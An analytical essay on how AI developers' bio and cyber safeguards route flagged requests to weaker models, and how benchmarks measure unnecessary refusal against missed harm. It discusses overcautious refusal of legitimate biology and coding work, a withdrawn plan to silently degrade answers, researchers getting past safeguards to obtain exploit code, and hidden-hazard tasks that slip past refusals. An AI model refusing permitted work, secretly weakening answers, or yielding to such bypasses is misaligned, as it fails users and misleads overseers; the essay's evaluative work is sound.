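Anthropic had planned a different approach to requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to train a model across many computers. Fable 5 would answer these itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. It could do this by rewriting the prompt, altering the model's activations or applying a small amount of extra training. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to this plan, which appeared in the system card, the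 document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, however frustrating, but objected that the silent measure misled users. Other critics worried that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably or use it for public-interest research.

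Anthropic backed down the day after launch and said that flagged requests about model development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can be narrower, which allowed Anthropic to launch quickly "with very few false positives". The company apologised and called this the wrong trade-off.

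The explanation is right that secrecy has a real advantage. Attackers who see that a request has failed can reword it until it gets through, but they may not notice a slightly worse answer. Secrecy also makes each false positive more harmful, because a user who isn't told may rely on the degraded answer instead of rephrasing the question or using another model. Users can't report errors they don't know about, so Anthropic would also have had trouble checking whether false positives really were rare. Under its own guidance for Claude, the model should not give watered-down help without telling the user, at least when the model itself decides to water it down.

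The visible fallback was harder to notice in some places than in others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer. Anyone who tested Fable 5 through Claude Code had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. In July, many users thought that Fable 5 had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes this impression to a classifier that passed the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, not to a change in Fable itself.

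### A suspension and a stricter classifier

Three days after launch, the US government applied export controls that barred Anthropic from serving either model to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

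Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. On Anthropic's own evidence, $\Delta H$ was close to zero for the behaviour in the report, because the fallback model could do the same thing. Blocking it therefore did little to stop attackers and took help away from programmers. The new classifier may still have been justified if it helped to end a suspension that had kept everyone from using the model.

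### What happened to missed harm in August

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent across its products. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give clinicians more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

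Anthropic published no comparable figure for how much harmful content the new classifier misses. It says only that it verified the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and "generally" could mean 99 per cent of the time or 85 per cent.

The size of the drop in fallbacks is not enough to judge an update. Suppose users send 10,000 biology questions, 100 of which Anthropic wants to restrict, and two different updates each reduce fallbacks by exactly 85 per cent.

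| | Harmless questions blocked | Restricted questions blocked | Total fallbacks | Restricted questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 9,500 | 100 | 9,600 | 0 |
| Update A | 1,340 | 100 | 1,440 | 0 |
| Update B | 1,360 | 80 | 1,440 | 20 |

Users would hardly notice the difference between A and B, but B lets through a fifth of the questions the classifier is supposed to stop.

Anthropic's changes could have increased or reduced the harm that the classifier misses. A diagram in the announcement shows the boundary moving so that the classifier blocks fewer requests. If the classifier's scores had stayed the same, this could only have left missed harm unchanged or increased it. But Anthropic also reports that the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which can reduce both missed harm and unnecessary blocks. To find out which effect was larger,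 Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same requests and have experts judge those that only the old one blocked.

The update eliminated about 85% of biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests. Unless the new classifier misses a great deal of harm, most of the biology fallbacks under the launch classifier were unnecessary.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic had published more evidence about harmful requests that get missed. In an outside partner's tests at launch, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These tests measure resistance to attack, so they don't show what share of harmful requests get through in everyday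 use.

### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model kept Fable 5's biological safeguards. Because the new model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, but it also allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

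The definition of a false positive may partly explain how the classifiers could have both a wider margin and fewer false positives. The system card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic does intend to block harmless requests inside the margin, so under this definition they need not count. The company's June and August announcements had called those blocks false positives. The September claim therefore doesn't show that the classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests overall.

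Neither definition includes a legitimate dual-use request, such as a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus. Anthropic intends to block such questions, so the classifier is working as intended, but the researcher still loses help. Benchmark scores can show some of the lost help that these definitions leave out. As paddo points out, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below the less restricted Mythos 5.1 on one coding test.

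The fallback model can also be a weak point. paddo reports that in the system card's attack tests, every successful attack ran on the model that had taken over from Fable. An evaluation would miss those attacks if it tested only the stronger model or counted every fallback as a harm prevented, so it needs to test the whole system, including how the weaker model handles the requests it receives.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the version that everyone can use. According to the Anthropic help page, flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology or a narrow set of model-development tasks go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are no longer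 sent to another model, though an earlier version of the page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, had listed them among the requests that another model might answer.

The current page still advises against using Fable for professional biology research and drug development, because a large fraction of dual-use questions are sent to a weaker model. The revisions since June have therefore helped patients, students and clinicians much more than they have helped research biologists.

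According to the same page, false positive rates as of September were lowest for biology, distillation and model development. These are also the areas where Anthropic, to disrupt coordinated attacks, charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything. The company evidently measures false positives by area, but the page doesn't give the rates.

### Was the strict launch justified?

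Anthropic's main argument is that one serious misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a blocked user only gets a weaker answer. The inequality above supports a wide margin if that is true. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere, and attackers can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. Legitimate research can also look dangerous, as when scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

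But a very large possible harm justifies a block only if the request could plausibly contribute to that harm and the stronger model would make it more likely. A question about the definition of protein fails the first condition, and the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report fail the second. The argument for blocking is much stronger for advanced virology.

Anthropic also argues that making the classifiers more precise before launch would have delayed general access to Fable 5. It estimates a delay of weeks or months, which is plausible because the August update came about eight weeks after launch. During a delay, biologists would have had to use an older model anyway, and everyone else would have gone without a model that worked well for them. The broad classifier was probably a better choice than a delay.

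A more precise classifier at launch would have been better still, and Anthropic might have had one if it had started earlier. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. Lambert estimates that the model was ready more than two months before its public release, though he bases this on the release of an earlier Mythos model. This evidence doesn't prove that Anthropic could have finished the work sooner, but its own planning was part of the reason it had to choose between a broad block and a delay.

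Critics have a stronger case against the restrictions on model development. Lambert suspected that they were meant to protect Anthropic's lead, while Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up developers who lack comparable safeguards. Restricting rivals would serve both purposes, so we can't tell from the restrictions which one mattered more. Making the fallback visible meant that users were no longer misled, but it didn't address Lambert's objection. Willison argued that the company should have dropped the whole category.

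### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI made a similar choice a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, including the flagship, Sol. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI calls this a deliberately conservative start and expects to reduce the effect on harmless users as it learns from real use.

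The safeguards work in several layers. OpenAI trains the models to behave safely. For Sol and Terra, activation classifiers monitor the model in sensitive areas and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe outputs, or look for patterns across many conversations that no single message would reveal.

The tenfold increase is hard to interpret because "potentially harmful" activity can include legitimate security work. Suppose the earlier safeguards blocked 10 requests per 100,000 and the new ones block 100. The additional 90 could be mostly attacks or mostly legitimate work by security professionals. Neither this figure nor Anthropic's 85 per cent reduction in fallbacks measures how often the safeguards are right.

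When a request is blocked, Anthropic's apps switch models automatically by default, while ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, give users the option to retry the request on a less capable model. Offering a retry makes it obvious that the first model did not answer, and lets the user decide whether a weaker answer is good enough. An automatic switch is quicker and keeps a long task going when nobody is watching, but the user may discover only later that another model did part of the work.

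OpenAI publishes estimates of how often its model Sol produces disallowed content in ordinary use. Before release, it had Sol rewrite the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the new replies automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, and that disallowed sexual content would rise to 0.07 per cent of replies, from 0.05 per cent with GPT-5.5. These estimates measure the model's own behaviour, not how well the cyber classifiers work, and automatic labels can be imprecise for rare events. But they show that a provider can estimate missed harm from realistic requests as well as from staged attacks.

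### Verified access

A single threshold treats a virologist and an anonymous stranger the same way when they ask the same question. Verified-access programmes let a provider set different thresholds for different users. Verifying that a user is a vetted researcher lowers $q$ in the inequality above. Suppose the odds that a certain virology question is malicious are 1 to 5,000 among the general public and 1 to 500,000 among vetted researchers. If $\Delta H$ is again 10,000 times $\Delta B$, the question should go to the weaker model when a member of the public asks it and to the stronger model when a vetted researcher does. The researcher probably also benefits more from a better answer, which strengthens the case for using the stronger model.

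When Fable 5 launched, members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyberdefenders, could use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. For a small number of biomedical researchers, Anthropic planned a version that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber ones. Each group would therefore get only the capabilities its work requires. By September, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offered relaxed safeguards to vetted users, and by November the company had expanded both this programme and its cybersecurity counterpart. OpenAI likewise reserves its most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders.

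These programmes help only people who can get into them. A professor can point to a university and a security analyst to an employer, but a self-taught programmer, a student or the parent of a child with a rare disease may have an equally legitimate question and no way to prove it. Researchers also had to wait for the programmes to open. In August, two months after launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research.

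Checks take time to set up, as the June suspension showed. The order restricted some users based on their nationality, which Anthropic could not verify quickly, so all users lost access. A provider that wants several thresholds has to build reliable checks before it needs them.

Verification also identifies users better than it predicts what they will do. An approved researcher may misuse the model, or a thief may take over an approved account, so providers still need some safeguards and monitoring for verified users. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

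The check has to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can type that they work in a laboratory, and a model that accepts the claim gives an impostor the same access as a vetted researcher. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

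## Measuring unnecessary refusal together with missed harm

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much their safeguards block, but not on how often those blocks are right. Outside researchers can't see users' requests, so they write their own, some that a system should answer and some that it should refuse. Their results depend heavily on which requests they write and what they count as a refusal.

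### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Models refuse very few ordinary requests, so a random sample makes a poor test of unnecessary refusal. XSTest, from 2023, uses harmless questions with alarming words. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 by hand, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings (killing a Python process), harmless targets (gutting a fish), fictional settings (building a weapon in Minecraft), historical events and the private details of fictional characters. The researchers then changed as few words as possible to produce 200 harmful counterparts.

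Refusal rates varied widely between types of question. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless questions. It refused 96 per cent of those with a safe setting, such as a video game, but only 12 per cent of those about public figures and organisations. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 harmless questions, and 13 of those 16 were about fictional characters' private details. A test with a different mix of types would have given both models different overall rates.

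Handwritten sets are small, and new models soon outgrow them. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the work:

1. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five harmless requests that other models might still refuse, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.
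3. Three other models voted on whether each new request was safe, and the researchers kept those that a majority accepted.

This produced 80,000 requests, but some of them are probably harmful. When Cui and colleagues compared the votes with expert labels, they found that the voting had let through 16 per cent of the harmful requests. They estimate that if 10 per cent of the rewritten requests were still harmful, about 1.8 per cent of the accepted ones would be harmful.

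The share of mislabeled requests may be higher in the hard subset of about 1,000 requests, the part of the test that researchers use most. Cui and colleagues chose requests for it that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Models are more likely to refuse a request that is harmful, so this method probably selected a disproportionate number of the mislabeled requests. It also makes refusal rates on the hard subset far higher than users would see in everyday use.

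By 2024, Llama 3 70B already answered nearly every harmless question in XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic tests of unnecessary refusal are nearly saturated, meaning that the six models tested refused hardly any of the prompts. But recent models still refuse many legitimate biology questions, so a good score on the old tests doesn't show that a model has stopped refusing unnecessarily.

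### Prompts that differ only in risk

If a model answers a harmless prompt and refuses a harmful one, it may have reacted to a difference in length, style or task. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tried to rule this out with 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group applies one protein-design task to three targets. In one group, the task is to design a protein that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. The researchers used public databases and official lists to label these targets benign, borderline and dual-use, respectively.

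The wording and the software named in the prompts also vary a little, but prompt length didn't differ significantly between levels, and no technical term appeared at only one level. If a model refuses only the toxin version, the target is the most likely reason.

However, a request can involve a target on an official list without being harmful. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom work, and classes it as routine research. RefusalBench's main score therefore rewards models for refusing a kind of request that BioSecBench-Refusal treats as legitimate. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that explicitly aim at harm and have no legitimate framing, which test for missed harm much more clearly.

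BioSecBench-Refusal tests whether AI agents can recognise a danger that the wording of a request doesn't reveal. It has 61 routine tasks, which are adapted from published research and often contain alarming words, and 46 "red-team" tasks that hide a hazard. In one red-team task, the user wants to produce a protein and supplies only a file with its sequence. The agent has to analyse the file to discover that the protein is toxic.

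For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts write 542 biology prompts, 398 that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Of the prompts to refuse, 249 cover knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. The other 149 cover dual-use research that the researchers would open to verified scientists but not to the public.

Many of the 144 permitted prompts are harmless questions close to a dangerous subject, which makes the test hard. But the permitted prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones, so a model could partly tell them apart by style. RefusalBench's matched groups largely avoid this problem.

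### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The easiest way to label replies is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues compared this with labelling by hand and labelling with GPT-4.

| Model and prompts | By hand: full refusals | By hand: partial refusals | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge, full and partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with system prompt, harmless | 38.0% | 21.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
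| GPT-4, harmless | 6.4% | 2.0% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B, harmful | 23.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

Phrase matching overstated how often GPT-4 refused. For example, when a user asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began its helpful reply with "I'm sorry", which was counted as a refusal. Phrase matching also missed most of Mistral's refusals. The GPT-4 judge did better but found few partial refusals, and it refused to label 11 of Mistral's most harmful replies. The methods still agreed on which models refused most, so the ranking of models was more reliable than the measured refusal rates.

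Phrase matching remains common. Lu and colleagues used it in 2026 to measure unnecessary refusals and called it standard practice. It can work well when models refuse in predictable words. Cui and colleagues found that phrase matching differed from a GPT-4 judge by 2.4 per cent for one model and 1.2 per cent for another.

Models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or sound willing but provide nothing. Li and colleagues therefore label replies only by what they contain. GPT-5.5, which they used to assign the labels, agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 replies.

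#### Partial answers

A yes-or-no label can't describe a reply that gives only part of what the user asked for. Weidener and colleagues use five labels: full answer, partial answer, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave a partial answer to 64 per cent of the dual-use prompts and refused 17 per cent directly or indirectly. Its refusal rate is therefore 17 per cent if partial answers count as answers and 81 per cent if they count as refusals.

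Nine of the 18 leading models in the study refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to at least a tenth of them. Only a third of these partial answers cited a safety concern. The others may have been incomplete for different reasons, so it would be wrong to count every partial answer as a cautious one.

Marshall and colleagues use a jury of three models that counts any substantive reply as an answer, even if it is incomplete, and counts a reply that gives only general or related information as a refusal. Counting partial answers is a sensible precaution for hazardous prompts, because part of an answer may be enough to help an attacker, though it can overstate missed harm. On harmless prompts, the same rule can understate lost help, because a user who got half of what they needed counts as fully helped.

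#### Judges that disagree

Missed harm is much harder to label consistently than unnecessary refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, gave the replies of 21 open models to two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. The judges' figures for unnecessary refusal correlated at 0.990, but their figures for harmful answers correlated at only 0.356. On prompts about hate speech, one judge found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies 0.11 per cent of the time, and the other found 1.12 per cent.

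The judges disagreed mostly about replies with disclaimers or indirect help. One of the researchers checked 50 disputed cases and reports agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 of them and the Qwen judge in 41. The two figures can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, so this check doesn't settle which judge is better.

#### Blocks by the provider

A provider's filter can also block a request before the model replies. In BioSecBench-Refusal, OpenAI's filter blocked 40 per cent of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4 per cent. The user loses the same help either way, but the developer needs to know the source because retraining the model would not stop the filter from blocking tasks. The filter also hides how the model would have handled those tasks.

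### Why a refusal rate misleads

Suppose that two models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Overall refusal rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Model B | 95 | 5 | 50% | 0.9 |

Model A could be tossing a coin, yet both models have the same refusal rate. Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests, tells them apart:

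$$J=P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmful})-P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmless}).$$

A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. J is negative if a model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

#### RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026, giving each model every prompt five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. The table shows seven of the models and gives J twice for each, once treating the dual-use prompts as the ones to refuse and once treating the 15 clearly harmful prompts as the ones to refuse.

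| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
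| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses the most but hardly distinguishes between benign and dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 ranks only seventh by refusal rate but has the highest J on both measures. Refusal rate is therefore a poor basis for ranking these models on safety.

Claude's overall refusal rate rose from 75 to 91 per cent between versions 4.6 and 4.7, but this doesn't show that it became safer. Version 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and 21 of the 23 prompts that only version 4.7 usually refused were benign. The change clearly made Claude less useful to legitimate researchers. It may also have had a benefit that the test missed, because the test couldn't show an improvement on the dual-use prompts and didn't include disguised attacks.

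A model's ranking can depend on which prompts are counted as harmful. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* places Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview third in its live results, which calculate J from the clearly harmful prompts, but eighth in the paper's main ranking, which uses the dual-use prompts. Gemini refused 96 per cent of the clearly harmful prompts but answered most of the dual-use ones, at least in part. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a model should help a stranger with tasks such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin.

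Differences in labelling may have distorted one result. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42 per cent of the dual-use prompts but only 11 per cent of the clearly harmful ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Weidener and colleagues used a jury of models to identify refusals of the dual-use prompts, but used phrase matching for the clearly harmful ones. Phrase matching can miss indirect refusals, which GPT-5.4 Mini often gives.

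The system prompt can also change the results. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative system prompts on five models, using a subset of 36 prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three. For those three, a refusal rate describes the model together with its system prompt.

*AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process audio, instead uses the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered. Model A would score 0.5 by this measure and Model B 0.95, but a score of 0.5 can mean the model does no better than chance. As with J, different pairs of error rates can give the same score.

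#### Hidden hazards

In BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards, which would give them a negative J. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the same superficial cues triggered both kinds of refusal.

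The test shows that a knowledgeable attacker could hide a hazard from safeguards that stop a legitimate scientist. It doesn't show that the safeguards are worse than useless. The researchers left alarming words in the routine tasks and avoided them in the hazardous ones, so any system that reacts to words would do badly, and many real attackers will be less careful.

More reasoning might help agents refuse hazardous tasks. Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks when judging them, compared with 13 per cent when asked to carry them out. The gain is small, and it is based on few cases because filters blocked many of the tasks before the agents could judge them.

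### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

In 2024, Cui and colleagues found a strong link between the two kinds of refusal. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no link between unnecessary refusals and harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.03. Four of their models illustrate why:

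| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful OR-Bench prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen does well on both measures, which suggests that safety doesn't require unnecessary refusals, although comparing only Llama and DeepSeek would suggest that it does. Airavata, a model for Hindi, does badly on both measures.

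Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe replies. A safe answer to a harmful prompt, such as one that corrects its premise, lowers the first count but doesn't raise the second. The studies also covered different models, and the 2026 audit left out commercial ones. The newer result shows that a high rate of unnecessary refusal doesn't guarantee safety but, given these differences, it doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared everywhere.

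The choice of test can change which of two models looks more helpful. Airavata refused 40.7 per cent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, while Teuken, a European model, refused 4.6 per cent. In XSTest, Airavata refused only 1.6 per cent of the harmless prompts and Teuken refused 11.1 per cent.

### Moving a threshold or telling requests apart better

A developer who wants fewer unnecessary refusals can change the threshold or improve the classifier's scores. The table compares two invented classifiers. For each one, the scores of harmless requests follow one bell curve and the scores of harmful requests follow another of the same width. The averages of the two curves are two standard deviations apart for the original classifier and three for the better one.

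| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Low | 97.7% | 50.0% | 0.48 |
| Original | Medium | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.68 |
| Original | High | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0.48 |
| Better | Medium | 97.7% | 15.9% | 0.82 |
| Better | High | 84.1% | 2.3% | 0.82 |

With the original classifier, every threshold that reduces unnecessary refusals lets more harmful requests through. The better classifier can refuse 84.1 per cent of harmful requests, as the original did at its medium threshold, while cutting unnecessary refusals from 15.9 to 2.3 per cent. It can instead keep unnecessary refusals at 15.9 per cent and refuse more harmful requests.

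If a classifier ranks requests badly, no threshold will make it useful. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six safety classifiers on 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal. Mistral's Shieldstral had a ranking quality of 0.41, so it usually scored a routine task as more dangerous than a hazardous one. Even at its most aggressive threshold, it caught only 24 per cent of the hazardous tasks and blocked more than half of the routine ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 76 per cent of the hazardous tasks but blocked 55 per cent of the routine ones, so its J, the difference between the two rates, was only 0.21.

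#### BioTIER's results

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models. Refusal rates on hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the permitted prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent. The permitted prompts it refused were mostly close to a dangerous subject.

Four of the models were retested in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5 per cent of the hazardous prompts, up from 45.5 per cent, while the share of permitted prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Nearly all its refusals now came from a filter outside the model, and none had before, so Google had probably added a new safeguard. This looks like better discrimination between hazardous and permitted prompts, because missed harm fell sharply and unnecessary refusal hardly changed. GPT-5.5 got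 worse by the same measure, with refusals of hazardous prompts falling from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent and almost no gain in answers to permitted ones.

In July, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* described unnecessary refusal as a problem for a minority of models, and even the worst answered about three quarters of the permitted prompts. But SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model whose safeguards resemble those of Fable 5.1, answered only 37.3 per cent of permitted prompts.

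A week later, it answered 56.7 per cent of the 144 harmless prompts, or about 28 more than before. It still refused nearly 99 per cent of the hazardous prompts, so its J rose from about 0.36 to 0.56. Anthropic may have improved the classifier's scores, but moving the threshold could have the same effect if almost no hazardous prompts score between the old value and the new one. Either way, the October setting had refused many harmless questions for almost no extra safety on this test.

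Grok 4.7, by contrast, became less likely to refuse hazardous prompts, with its refusal rate falling from 88.5 to about 80 per cent over the month. Its answers to permitted prompts rose only slightly, staying between 97 and 99 per cent. Its J was still about 0.79, well above that of Opus 5.5, but it let through about 20 of every 100 hazardous prompts, compared with about 1 for Opus. To decide which is better, we need to know how common harmful requests are and how much damage each kind of error does.

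### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its blocks are correct.

As with abstentions, the share of blocks that are correct depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would be 99 per cent for the same classifier. J is 0.94 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the base rate. J is therefore useful for comparing how well systems tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same test, but it can't show how many legitimate users a system will turn away.

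It can't choose a threshold either. The table shows three possible settings for the same million requests.

| Harmful detected | Harmless flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94 |
| 97% | 2% | 97 | 19,998 | 0.95 |
| 98% | 10% | 98 | 99,990 | 0.88 |

J is highest at 97 per cent detection. But raising detection from 95 to 97 per cent catches two more harmful requests and blocks 9,999 more harmless ones, or about 5,000 for each extra harmful request caught. That would be a bad trade if the harmful requests were for insults, but it might be a good one if they were for help with a biological weapon.

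We can work out when it is worthwhile from the costs. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $c_m$ the cost of a missed harm and $c_r$ the cost of an unnecessary refusal. The expected cost per request is

$$\pi\,c_m\,(1-D)+(1-\pi)\,c_r\,F,$$

where $D$ is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The threshold with the lowest cost is the one that maximises

$$D-kF,\qquad\text{where}\qquad k=\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_r}{\pi\,c_m}.$$

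J is the special case in which $k=1$. Choosing the threshold with the highest J therefore makes sense only if a missed harm is exactly $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. With 100 harmful requests in a million, that ratio is 9,999. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, it would be 99, even though each error would do the same damage as before.

If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, the 95 per cent setting is the best of the three overall. If it is 100,000 times as bad, the 98 per cent setting is best, even though it has the lowest J.

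The same calculation can reverse the ranking of Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5. Using BioTIER's rates and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, Opus has the lower expected loss if a missed harm is more than about 22,000 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. A ratio that high is plausible for the most dangerous biology but much less plausible for routine dual-use questions. The calculation also exaggerates how much Opus's unnecessary refusals affect ordinary users, because many of BioTIER's permitted prompts are close to a dangerous subject, while most real biology questions are not.

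## What unnecessary refusals cost the people refused

The cost formula in the previous section uses the same value, $c_r$, for every unnecessary refusal, but some refusals do more harm than others. Someone who wanted a definition can look it up in seconds, while an engineer whose agent stops halfway through a repair may have to start again.

If the refused answer would have been worth $B$ to the user and the next best answer is worth $B'$, the immediate cost is

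$$c_r=(B-B')+s,$$

where $s$ is the cost of getting the substitute, such as the time it takes to rephrase the question or set up another model. An automatic fallback keeps $s$ low. Some losses come later. People who stop trusting a system may not ask it again, even when it could help. A refusal can also let something bad happen that a good answer would have prevented, such as a longer break-in at a company whose defenders are waiting for an analysis.

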